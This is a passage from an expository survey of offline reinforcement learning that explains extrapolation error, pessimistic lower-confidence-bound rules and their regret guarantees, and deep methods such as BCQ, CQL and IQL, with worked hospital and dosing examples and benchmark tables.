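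| Offline method | Median score | Games in which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQN | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with Adam, a different optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which predicts the distribution of returns | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM, which trains on random mixtures of value estimates | 123.8% | 49 |

The original DQN still did worse than the agent that produced its data in most games, but the other methods usually did better. These agents had some help from the environment, though. Their scores began to fall after too many updates, and the researchers used test games to decide when to stop training, which a hospital couldn't do if it had no way to try its policy.

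Agarwal and colleagues also revisited the final-buffer experiment on three simulated robot tasks. TD3 learned a much better policy offline than the DDPG agent that had collected the data, and did about as well as BCQ, a method that keeps the learner close to the recorded actions. So the original failure was probably due in part to DDPG.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replied with data from a single policy. A partly trained DQN agent, which also took some random actions, generated 10 million steps for each of nine Atari games. DQN, QR-DQN and REM all performed poorly when trained on these data. Even QR-DQN, the best of the three, generally did worse than the agent that had collected the data, with that agent's random actions included.

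The smaller dataset is probably not the main reason. When Agarwal and colleagues kept a random tenth of their recorded play, about 5 million steps, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched online DQN on most of the five Atari games they tested. With 1% of the data, performance fell drastically. So 5 million steps from an agent's whole training history seem to have been more useful than 10 million from one policy, although the two studies used different games and settings.

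A training history contains data from many different policies, including bad ones. It also contains the original agent's corrections, because whenever that agent overrated an action and tried it, the disappointing result went into the records. Later learners probably make many of the same mistakes, so these results can help correct them too. The concurrent and tandem experiments show that another agent's corrections aren't always enough, but more varied data is more likely to include the ones a learner needs.

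A learner that ignores uncertainty therefore needs data on the actions it might wrongly come to prefer, as well as on the good ones. Such data is easiest to collect in small problems. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG could learn to swing up a pendulum and control a two-jointed arm from 5,000 steps of random behaviour. In larger problems, random actions seldom reach enough of the important states, so deliberate exploration can work better. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022) reports that ordinary TD3 consistently beat three methods designed for offline learning when the data came from programs that explored without a task to perform.

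Many of the records in exploration data may be irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues found that agents trained on data from pure exploration did much worse on two difficult tasks than agents trained on task-oriented data. On one of these tasks, rewarding the data-collecting agent for both exploration and success worked better than rewarding success alone.

Most existing datasets don't come from exploration or a long history of learning. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues used a single policy because real systems generally run one policy for a fixed period. Hospital records are probably closer to the single-policy case, since doctors avoid treatments they expect to fail.

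## Should a learner assume the worst about actions it has barely seen?

Hospital records seldom contain the failed treatments that would correct a learner's overestimates, and nobody can add them later. To compensate, a pessimistic learner ranks actions using deliberately low estimates, which it lowers further for actions with less data. An action then needs more than one or two lucky results to rank first.

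### The lower confidence bound rule

The simplest pessimistic rule gives each action a score and picks the highest:

score = estimated value − margin

An action's score is a lower confidence bound if the action's true value is above it with high probability. An exploration bonus is a similar margin, but it is added to the estimated value rather than subtracted from it.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies a margin. It states that the average of n independent rewards exceeds the true value by b or more with probability at most exp(−2nb²). With k actions, we can set this probability to 0.05/k for each, so that all k bounds hold together at least 95% of the time. Solving for b gives

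margin = √(ln(k/0.05)/(2n))

For the hospital that gave treatment A to 1,000 patients and treatment B to 4, the margins are 4 points and 68 points. The scores are 66% for A and 32% for B, so the hospital keeps A. B would need 16 recoveries out of 16 to overtake A. If B really cures 80% of patients, this caution leaves the hospital's cure rate 10 points lower than it could be.

In the thousand-action problem, the greedy rule nearly always passes over the good action, which has 10,000 trials, for one of 999 bad ones with a single trial each. The margins are 0.022 for the well-tested action and 2.2 for each of the others, which corrects the ranking:

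| Action's record | Greedy estimate | Lower confidence bound | Bayesian score, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 successes in 10,000 trials | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 success in 1 trial | 1.00 | −1.2 | 0.67 |
| 1 failure in 1 trial | 0.00 | −2.2 | 0.33 |

A success rate can't be negative, so a lower bound of −1.2 is no more informative than a bound of 0. The bound is this low because the Hoeffding margin for one trial is very wide. The rule would pick the well-tested action even if all 10,000 of its trials had failed, because its bound of −0.02 would still be higher than −1.2. When the margins are wide enough, the rule picks the action with the most trials.

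The last column of the table shows that Bayesian shrinkage also ranks the actions correctly, without deliberate pessimism. With a uniform prior, s successes in n trials give a score of (s + 1)/(n + 2). This correction is much milder than the Hoeffding rule's. An action would overtake the well-tested one after 98 successes in a row, compared with about 4,800 under the Hoeffding rule.

But the Bayesian estimate of 0.67 is far too high for an action that succeeds 1% of the time, and the ranking is right only because the well-tested action is so good. If the well-tested action succeeded 60% of the time, the Bayesian rule would pick a lucky action and the pessimistic rule would not. A hierarchical model could learn from the 999 results that such actions rarely succeed, while the lower confidence bound needs no prior.

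### Why only the best action needs good coverage

Suppose that every lower bound holds, and that the best action's estimate is too low by no more than its margin. Then

true chosen ≥ estimated chosen − margin of chosen ≥ estimated best − margin of best ≥ true best − 2 × margin of best

The middle step holds because the chosen action has the highest score. Regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best action. In the thousand-action problem, this bound is 4.5 points, however wide the other 999 margins are. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) regard this inequality as folklore and note that proofs about optimistic exploration use the same logic.

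The same argument works with any other action x in place of the best one, which gives

regret ≤ min over x of [(true best − true x) + 2 × margin of x]

A pessimistic learner still loses little if the data barely cover the best action but cover a nearly equal one well. Buckman and colleagues proved a general regret bound whose second part is the largest overestimate of any option, and pessimism removes that part.

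The margins must differ between actions for this to help, because subtracting the same constant from every estimate leaves the choice unchanged. Buckman and colleagues also analyse partial pessimism, in which the learner subtracts only a fraction α of each margin. For a single decision, their bound becomes

regret ≤ min over x of [(true best − true x) + (1 + α) × margin of x] + (1 − α) × largest margin

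If all the margins are equal, α cancels out and pessimism makes no difference. If one action has a huge margin and a good action has a small one, α = 1 gives the best bound.

### Pessimism over many steps

Bootstrapping mixes errors from different steps, so a sequence of decisions needs more careful accounting. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, measure the error one step at a time. They compare each action's estimate with the value it would have if the learner knew the true rewards and transition probabilities for that step but kept its own estimates for the next one. We can call the difference the one-step error. For a task with a fixed number of steps, regret is exactly the sum of three parts:

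- Spurious correlation is the total one-step overestimate along the path that the learned policy takes.
- Intrinsic uncertainty is the total one-step underestimate along the path that the best policy takes.
- Optimisation error is the estimated value of the best policy's actions minus that of the learned policy's actions, added up over the states that the best policy reaches. It is zero or negative if the learner always picks the action with the highest estimate.

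In the patient example, the usual dose on Wednesday was worth 60 points, while the rare dose was worth 40 but was estimated at 100. Ignoring discounting, the three parts are 60, 0 and 60 − 100 = −40, which add up to a regret of 20. Tuesday's estimate is inflated too, but it correctly reflects Wednesday's wrong estimate, so its one-step error is zero and the sum counts the mistake only once.

Spurious correlation is so named because the same data determine both the errors and the learned policy, as in the optimizer's curse. Intrinsic uncertainty is ordinary estimation error, because the best policy doesn't depend on the data. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that no method can eliminate this uncertainty.

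Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. For each state and action at the current step, use the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
3. Subtract a penalty that reflects the uncertainty of that estimate.
4. Raise any negative result to zero, and lower any result that exceeds the largest possible remaining reward.
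5. Pick the action with the highest result in each state, and use that result as the state's value when moving back one step.

The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the error of the estimate in step 2 for every state, action and step at once. One-step overestimates then disappear everywhere, and spurious correlation disappears with them. What remains is the underestimation along the best policy's path, which at each step is at most one penalty for the error in the data and another for the deliberate subtraction:

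regret ≤ 2 × average total penalty along the best policy's path

If that path has ten steps with an average penalty of 0.02 per step, regret is at most 0.4 out of a possible total reward of 10. Penalties on other paths don't affect this bound, however large they are.

Jin, Yang and Wang also derive the penalty for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. If each state-action pair has its own feature, as in a table, the penalty for a pair that appears n times is β/√(n + 1), close to the usual 1/√n scaling. With K recorded runs that cover the best policy's path well, regret is at most of order d^(3/2) × H²/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no method can improve on this bound except in the powers of d and H.

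These results require no minimum coverage, and the data collectors may have chosen actions in any way, even adaptively. But rewards and next states must depend only on the recorded state and action. This rules out confounding, so the guarantee doesn't cover data from a hospital whose doctors based treatments on information they didn't record.

### Between expert data and full coverage

Imitation works well when the data come from an expert, and greedy learning works well when the data cover everything. Most datasets fall between these extremes. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad and colleagues place a dataset on this range by C*, its coverage ratio for the best policy alone. C* equals 1 if the best policy produced all the data. For a single decision, it is 1 divided by the best action's share of the data.

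A lower confidence bound rule provably has average regret of order √(C*/N), apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of records and C* is 1 divided by the best action's share of them. When the best action supplies half the data or less, no rule can do much better in the worst case.

When the best action supplies more than half of the records, picking the most frequent action and ignoring the results works better than the pessimistic rule. If the best action has a 60% share, Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound on the regret of picking the most frequent action is 0.13 with 100 records and about a billionth with 1,000. The pessimistic rule would need very wide margins to match this, and with such margins it would fail on datasets where the best action is less common. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single margin is ideal in both cases.

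Copying the most frequent action can fail badly once there are several kinds of situation. Suppose a policy will meet two kinds of patient equally often, and the records consist of:

- 32% patients of the first kind who got the right treatment
- 32% patients of the second kind who got the right treatment
- 36% patients of the second kind who got the wrong treatment

C* is 0.50/0.32, or about 1.6, so the data are fairly close to expert data. Yet the most common treatment for the second kind of patient is the wrong one, and more records like these wouldn't help. The example works only because the mix of patients in the records differs from the mix the policy will meet. If the two were the same, a C* below 2 would mean the right treatment was the most common one for every kind of patient.

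The pessimistic rule handles such data well. With S ≥ 2 kinds of situation, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

apart from logarithmic factors, and that no rule can do much better for any value of C*. For expert data, C* − 1 is zero and the regret shrinks like 1/N, as it does for imitation. For other data, it shrinks like 1/√N. The rule doesn't need to know C* to achieve this.

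The results are less complete for sequences of decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, their guarantee requires about 10,000 times as much data as they can prove is necessary. They believe that better penalties would close this gap.

### Four learners on the same data

Buckman and colleagues compared two kinds of pessimistic learner with imitation and greedy learning. The uncertainty-penalised learner subtracts more from an action's estimated value when the data contains fewer records of that action. The stay-close learner penalises a policy for choosing actions more or less often than they appear in the data.

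The stay-close penalty is cruder. It treats every departure from the data as if the uncertainty were as large as possible, so switching to a well-tested action costs as much as switching to an untested one. It also fails to shrink as data accumulate. From this, Buckman and colleagues predicted how the learners would behave:

| Learner | When it should do well | With ever more data |
|---|---|---|
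| Imitation | The data come from a good policy | Stays at that policy's level |
| Greedy | The data include many random actions | Approaches the best policy |
| Uncertainty-penalised | The data cover a near-optimal policy | Approaches the best policy |
| Stay-close | The data come from a good policy | Improves on imitation but can stop short of the best policy |

On the 8-by-8 grid, averages over 1,000 runs followed these patterns, both as the data went from random to optimal behaviour and as the dataset grew from 1 move to 200,000. The uncertainty-penalised learner performed best overall.

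The researchers then trained neural networks on 500,000 recorded steps from each of four MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari games. They tested only the stay-close form of pessimism because they knew of no sound way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. Greedy learning again did well on random data and poorly on data from a near-optimal policy. The stay-close learner matched a near-optimal policy when the data came from one, and improved somewhat on the recorded behaviour when the data were more varied. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, while greedy learning was nearly optimal on data with intermediate randomness.

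The MinAtar experiments used only three runs per setting and didn't test the kind of pessimism that did best on the grid. The researchers chose the penalty strengths for the grid by manual search, although they warn elsewhere that such tuning requires trying policies in the environment, which an offline learner can't do.

The experiments also used a far weaker penalty than the theory prescribes. They seem to have left out the full stay-close penalty's factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 on the grid. With even 1% of the full penalty, the learner would have been identical to imitation. The experiments therefore support moderate pessimism more than they support the version with the guarantee.

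### Logged decisions

A website that logs its propensities can apply the same idea to whole policies. Swaminathan and Joachims call their version counterfactual risk minimisation. It estimates each policy's value by inverse-propensity weighting, with clipped weights, and picks the policy with the highest

estimated value − λ × standard error

On the site where the only visitor to see advertisement B clicked on it, the unclipped estimates are 10.1% for A and 100% for B, and the standard errors calculated from the same records are 3 points and 100 points. With λ = 1, subtracting one standard error from each estimate gives A a score of about 7 and B a score of 0, so the site keeps A. It would also keep A with any other λ above about 0.93.

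The penalty comes from a bound on the true average loss of every policy in the set, which holds with high probability:

true loss ≤ estimated loss + √(18 × variance × Q/n) + 15MQ/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of records, M is the cap on the weights, and Q is larger for more flexible sets of policies. The variance differs between policies, so the policy that minimises the whole bound may not be the one that minimises the estimated loss.

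Swaminathan and Joachims tested this on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the data, let it assign labels, and recorded only how many it got wrong. They then trained new policies on these logs with and without the variance penalty, using two optimisers. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item over ten runs:

| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
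|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| No penalty, batch optimiser | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| Penalty, batch optimiser | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| No penalty, stochastic optimiser | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| Penalty, stochastic optimiser | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |

The penalty helped in all eight comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant, but the size of the benefit varied a lot. On Scene, the penalty reduced errors by 2% with one optimiser and 25% with the other, so part of the gain may come from easier optimisation rather than from avoiding uncertain policies. With the batch optimiser, most of the improvement over the logging policy came without the penalty, except on TMC, where the penalty contributed about half.

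The variance penalty is awkward to optimise. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, propose applying the stay-close idea instead, by penalising the distance between the new policy's parameters and the logging policy's. Their bound on a policy's loss increases with the policy's divergence from a prior chosen before seeing the data, and the logging policy can serve as that prior. They report that the distance penalty is simpler and faster than the variance penalty and about as accurate, sometimes more so. The distance penalty also beat a standard penalty on large parameters whenever the logging policy was better than random choice.

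Because clipping biases the estimates, Jin, Ren and colleagues object that it may spoil the main advantage of pessimism, a regret that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. Their own method, pessimistic policy learning, leaves the weights unclipped. It picks the policy with the highest

estimated value − β × V

where V is the largest of three measures of how much the estimate could vary. One of the three, for T records, is

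(1/T) × √(sum over all records of 1/propensity of the action that the policy would choose)

V depends on the propensities, so it is large for a policy that favours rare actions even if those actions never appear in the data. On the website with 100 visitors, V is 0.1 for "always show A" and 1 for "always show B".

With high probability, regret is at most 2β times the V of the best policy. If the best policy chooses only actions with propensity at least p, regret is of order √(d/(pT)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the flexibility of the set of policies. The corresponding guarantee for greedy learning replaces p with the smallest propensity of any action. Jin, Ren and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than theirs in the worst case.

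The proof uses an extremely conservative value of β. With it, the site choosing between two advertisements would need about 1.7 million visitors to guarantee a regret of at most 10 points, even though 99% of visitors see the better advertisement. In practice, Jin, Ren and colleagues choose β by cross-validation, training on part of the data and evaluating on the rest.

The method needs the true propensities, which analysts have to estimate when they use hospital records. Extending it to that setting is an open problem, and Jin, Ren and colleagues expect it to be difficult.

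In simulations, pessimism sometimes led to a good action even when the best one had little data. In one, the best of five actions supplied 10% of the data and a slightly worse one supplied 80%. The pessimistic rule and the rule it was compared with both tended to miss the best action, but the pessimistic rule found the second-best. Both did badly when the best actions were very rare in the data. When coverage alternated between good and bad actions, a small pessimism penalty helped, but a large one could do harm.

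Jin, Ren and colleagues also used 33 real classification datasets. They treated each class as an action, with a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, plus noise. A Thompson sampling program collected the training data, and they compared the learned policies on separate data. Pessimistic learning beat greedy learning on many of the datasets, especially where the minimum propensity was low. Where it was higher, the two performed about equally well. The text does not include a count of wins or an average gain. The decisions and rewards were simulated, so the data are only partly real.

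### The case against pessimism

Xiao and colleagues argue that the theoretical case for pessimism is weaker than it looks. They study rules that score each action by

average reward + α/√n

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive α makes it optimistic. Optimism seems perverse offline, since the learner never gets to try the actions it favours. Yet Xiao and colleagues prove that, for every α from the full negative margin to the full positive one, the worst-case regret is at most

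12 × √(ln(k/δ)/n_min)

Here k is the number of actions, n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried action, and δ is a small number that depends on k and n_min. They also prove that no rule can have a worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n_min. So pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules all have the lowest possible worst-case regret, apart from logarithmic factors.

The best action might be the one with the fewest trials, in which case every rule is limited by how little data there is about that action. In the thousand-action problem, the smallest trial count, n_min, is 1, so none of the rules has a useful guarantee.

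On particular problems, the rules behave very differently. According to Xiao and colleagues' bounds, each has low regret under a different condition:

| Rule | What the data must cover well |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | At least one good action |
| Optimistic | Every action worse than some good action |
| Greedy | Some good action and every action worse than it |

Pessimism can lose if we reverse the thousand-action problem. Suppose 999 actions succeed 10% of the time and have 10,000 trials each, while one new action succeeds 99% of the time and has a single trial. The pessimistic rule always picks one of the 999, so its regret is 89 points. The greedy rule picks the new action whenever its one trial succeeded, so its average regret is about 0.9 points. The optimistic rule always picks the new action and has no regret.

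The Bayesian rule with a uniform prior also picks the new action, scoring it 0.67 after a success or 0.33 after a failure. It gets both versions of the problem right because it treats an untested action as average, which is worse than the good action in the original problem and better than the bad ones in the reversed problem.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can be nearly the best on every problem, even with only two actions. A rule that leans towards one action does better than an impartial rule when that action is the better one. No single rule can match both the rule that leans towards the first action and the one that leans towards the second, and the ratio of its regret to that of the better-suited rule grows without limit as data accumulate.

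This result sounds worse than it is, because the ratio compares two very small numbers. In the pair of problems used in the proof, with at least 100 trials of each action, an impartial rule picks the wrong action less than one time in three million. The reversed thousand-action problem is a more serious objection, because the regret there is large.

The proofs in favour of pessimism are consistent with this because they compare learning rules over a different set of problems. Jin, Yang and Wang; Rashidinejad and colleagues; and Jin, Ren and colleagues all prove that pessimism is close to optimal among problems where the data cover the best policy to a given degree. Greedy learning can do far worse on such problems. Xiao and colleagues instead fix the number of trials of each action and allow any action to be the best. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one can reasonably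 expect the data to cover the best policy well, which depends on who collected the data and how.

Xiao and colleagues do propose a standard by which pessimism does better. They divide a rule's regret on each problem by the error that a good estimator would make in estimating the best action's value if it were known which action was best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio is at most a constant times √(ln n), where n is the total number of records, but for the greedy and optimistic rules it can exceed any such limit. In the original thousand-action problem, the estimate for the best action is typically off by about 0.1 points, while the greedy rule's regret is 98 points.

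This standard gives less weight to regret when the data contain little information about the best action, which is when pessimism fails. It therefore describes what pessimism is good at, and Xiao and colleagues present it that way. Someone who worries about overlooking a good but rarely tried action has no reason to adopt this standard.

A different argument favours pessimism when there are many actions. Suppose that m of the k actions, picked at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one trial each. Under Xiao and colleagues' regret bounds, the optimistic rule can have the better bound only if the well-tested actions are exactly the m worst ones. If half the actions are well tested, the chance that the pessimistic rule has the better bound is at least 50% with two actions, 83% with four and 99.6% with ten. In their simulations, which measured actual regret, the two rules were each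 best about half the time with two actions, but as the number of actions grew, the pessimistic rule was best on nearly every problem.

The argument is based only on how often each rule wins, and leaves out how much the pessimistic rule loses when it is wrong. It also assumes that how often an action has been tried is unrelated to how good it is. If doctors tend to use the treatments that work, a good action is more likely to be well tested, and the case for pessimism is stronger. Pessimism does worst when doctors have thoroughly tested several poor treatments and hardly used a good new one.

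## How do deep reinforcement learning methods keep untested actions in check?

A lower confidence bound depends on how often the data contain each action. A robot that can apply any force to its joints almost never repeats an action exactly, so nearly every count would be one or zero. Neural networks don't provide a reliable margin of error either. Deep reinforcement learning methods therefore use cruder substitutes. Some keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and others lower the estimated values of unrecorded ones or avoid evaluating them at all. Still others train several networks and treat the estimate for an action as unreliable when the networks' predictions differ.

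### Keep the policy near the data

After their experiments with the Hopper robot, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning). It trains a generative model G to produce actions like those in the records. In state s, the policy draws actions a₁, …, aₙ from G and picks

the aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) for which Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)) is highest

where ξ is a small adjustment that another network learns. However much the critic overrates some strange action, the policy can't choose it unless G proposes something similar. For a version that uses a table, in problems where each action always has the same result, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the records has no extrapolation error. They also prove that this version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. With neural networks, the protection is only as good as G.

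BEAR, a method from 2019, lets the policy choose freely within a limit:

maximise the average Q(s, a) for actions a from π, subject to MMD(π, data) ≤ ε

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two samples of actions are, and it is zero when they are identical. It is meant to serve as a support constraint, which lets the policy choose any action in the records, even a rare one.

TD3+BC, from 2021, is simpler. It adds an imitation term to the actor of TD3, the actor-critic method with two critics. Apart from a rescaling of Q, the actor maximises the average, over recorded states and actions, of

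Q(s, π(s)) − λ × (π(s) − a)²

The effect of λ is easy to see in the earlier dosing example, where the records stop at a dose of 5 and the network extrapolates in a straight line up to the maximum, 10. If the recorded doses are spread evenly from 0 to 5, the imitation term pulls the policy towards their average, 2.5:

| Imitation weight λ | Dose chosen | Network's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
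| 0 | 10 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 38 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |

With a perfect support constraint, the policy would choose a dose of 5, worth 35. The imitation term can do slightly better because it allows doses just beyond those in the data, but only if λ is about right. The right λ can't be determined from the records, and choosing the one with the highest estimate would give the worst dose in the table.

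### Lower the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the critic instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to minimise

α × average over s of [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

The second half is ordinary Q-learning. The first half is a penalty with two parts. One part is the logarithm of a sum over all actions, which is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest action values. The other part raises the values of the recorded actions. If the recorded actions already have the highest values, the two effects nearly cancel.

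The size of the correction is easiest to calculate with a table of values and a more general penalty, in which the downward push falls on actions according to some chosen distribution μ. Let β(a) be an action's share of the records in a state. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives

α × [μ(a) − β(a)] + β(a) × [Q(s, a) − target] = 0

and therefore

Q(s, a) = target − α × [μ(a)/β(a) − 1]

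If μ is the policy under evaluation, the fraction is the coverage ratio for that action. In the hospital's records, the policy "always give B" has a ratio of 251 for B, so B's estimate falls from 100% to 100% − 250α. With α = 0.2 percentage points, the estimate is 50%, B's true recovery rate in the example. A's ratio is 0, so its estimate rises from 70% to 70.2%.

That small rise explains why CQL's main theorem is about policies and not single actions. Averaged over the actions that policy π takes, the correction is

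α × [Σ π(a)²/β(a) − 1]

which is never negative. If α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, then with high probability the estimated value of π in every recorded state is no higher than its true value. Individual actions can still be overrated, as A is here. Dropping the upward push gives a lower bound for every action, but the estimates are then lower than they need to be.

The theorems also have conditions that are hard to meet in practice. To keep the proofs simple, Kumar and colleagues assume that every action has some chance of appearing in every recorded state, although absent actions are much of the problem. The necessary α depends on unknown properties of the environment, and they either adjust it automatically or use a fixed constant. The lower bound also requires the policy to change slowly during learning. The results cover tables, linear models and some neural networks,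 but Kumar and colleagues leave rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

A lower bound on a policy's value also doesn't guarantee that the policy is good. A separate theorem limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the behaviour policy, but this limit is loose where data are scarce.

CQL's penalty depends on each action's share of the records, not on the number of records. Four records of B among 1,004 produce the same correction as four million among 1,004 million, unless someone lowers α. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, CQL maximises the estimated return minus a penalty for differing from the behaviour policy. It is therefore closer to the stay-close learner that Buckman and colleagues tested than to a lower confidence bound.

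### Predicted and actual values

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether CQL's estimates were low in practice. They trained policies on three Hopper datasets, then compared the value that each critic predicted for its policy with the discounted return that the policy earned. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" data add records from an expert, and "mixed" data combine several policies. The table gives predicted minus actual value:

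| Method | Medium-expert | Mixed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the upward push | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | +66 | +1,399 | +4 |
| Lowest of 2 critics | +3.7 million | +15 million | +26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 critics | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |

For scale, a good Hopper policy earns roughly 3 points per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its return is around 300. CQL's errors are moderate on that scale and are always underestimates, which are the safer kind of error. Taking the minimum of two critics, which helps a lot in online learning, gave no useful protection here. BEAR was accurate on the medium data but not on the mixed data. The test shows that CQL can stop runaway estimates, but because all three datasets involve the same robot, it doesn't show how reliably CQL does so elsewhere.

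A recent method lowers the values of unseen actions without CQL's smooth maximum. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, add random noise to each recorded action a to get a nearby action a′, then train

Q(s, a′) towards (the usual target for a) − (distance from a to a′)²

If the target for a recorded action is 35, an action 3 units away gets a target of 26. The network therefore also trains on actions that nobody took, and its values slope down away from the recorded actions instead of continuing in a straight line.

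Oh and Lee measured how often a randomly chosen action had a higher estimated value than the recorded one. On medium Hopper data, the rate was 38% for TD3+BC and 4% for TD3 with the noise penalty. Not every such case is an error, because a random action is occasionally better than the recorded one, but 38% is implausibly high for a robot that can already hop.

Too little noise leaves most of the unseen actions without training data. With too much, the effects of different recorded actions blur together, and actions far from all of them can become overrated again.

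### Learn values from recorded actions only

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), also from 2021, never asks the critic about an unrecorded action during value learning. Besides Q(s, a), it learns a value V(s) for each state. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, give its two objectives:

minimise the average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

minimise the average of w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below

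Both averages cover only recorded actions. The second objective, the expectile loss, makes V(s) the average value of the recorded actions when τ = 0.5. As τ approaches 1, the loss gives more weight to values above V(s), and V(s) moves towards the highest value among those actions. IQL can thus approximate the maximum in Q-learning's target without evaluating actions outside the data.

It also gives little weight to rare actions. In the earlier example of a patient on Wednesday, the usual dose had an accurate estimate of 60 points and the rare dose a lucky one of 100. Suppose 99 patients in this state got the usual dose and one got the rare dose. Setting the derivative of the expectile loss to zero gives

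99 × (1 − τ) × (V − 60) = τ × (100 − V)

so V is 60.4 for τ = 0.5, 63.3 for τ = 0.9 and 80 for τ = 0.99. Ordinary Q-learning would use 100. The same arithmetic applies if the rare dose really is worth 100, in which case IQL undervalues the state.

IQL still needs a policy, and a common way to get one is advantage-weighted regression (AWR). AWR imitates the recorded actions but weights each one by exp(α × (Q(s, a) − V(s))), so the policy mostly copies actions that did better than usual.

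### Penalise disagreement

Networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones elsewhere. The spread of their predictions can therefore serve as a rough measure of uncertainty.

The simplest version trains N critics and uses the lowest estimate. It fails when the critics make the same mistake. In the dosing example, two critics might both estimate the value of a dose of 5 at 35. If both estimates rise by 2 per unit above that dose, they reach 45 at a dose of 10, so the minimum is also 45. If one rises by 2 per unit and the other falls by 1, the minimum at 10 is 30, and the policy stays at 5.

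EDAC, from 2021, encourages this second outcome. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, write its extra training loss as

η/(N − 1) × the average, over recorded actions, of the sum over pairs i ≠ j of ∇Qᵢ · ∇Qⱼ

Here ∇Qᵢ is the direction in which critic i's estimate rises fastest as the action changes, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The product is 2 × 2 = 4 for the first pair of critics and 2 × (−1) = −2 for the second, so training favours critics whose estimates rise in different directions. The minimum of the critics' estimates then tends to fall as an action moves away from the data.

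Other methods train several models of the environment, then let the policy practise inside them. In Jackson and colleagues' version of MOPO, the reward for a simulated step is

average predicted reward − η × standard deviation of the models' predictions of how the state will change

MOReL, another method from 2020, instead ends a simulated run with a large penalty when the models' predictions for a step differ too much. With either method, the policy can learn from simulated experience that isn't in the records, as long as the models make similar predictions about it. But models trained on the same data can also make similar predictions that are wrong.

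Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement to choose the actions that go into the training targets. Their lower bound for two critics is

(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − β × |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

With β = 1, the setting used throughout, this bound is the lower of the two estimates. The method adds a second policy, which moves each of the learned policy's actions a limited distance in the direction that raises the bound fastest. The learner uses these adjusted actions both to train the critics and to improve the policy.

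Adding this to TD3+BC brought the estimates much closer to the policies' actual returns. On medium data from the HalfCheetah robot, the average error fell from 133 to 17, compared with 36 for CQL. In a maze task, it fell from 86 to 54, almost the same as CQL's 55, so the advantage over older methods isn't uniform. The comparison doesn't separate overestimates from underestimates.

### What do the benchmarks show?

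Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of datasets for simulated tasks, where a score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The next table averages Kumar and colleagues' results over three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). SAC has no correction for learning offline.

| Source of the data | SAC | Imitation | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 15 | 5 | 14 | 18 |
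| Partly trained policy | −1 | 24 | 40 | 61 |
| Expert | −1 | 114 | 108 | 123 |
| Random policy and expert | 20 | 4 | 12 | 98 |

Without a correction, SAC learned almost nothing from data collected by partly trained or expert policies, which contain few alternatives to the usual actions. CQL was hardly better than SAC on random data, where pessimism can't do much because there are few good actions to prefer. CQL's clearest gain was on the combined data, where the learner had to work out which half to copy.

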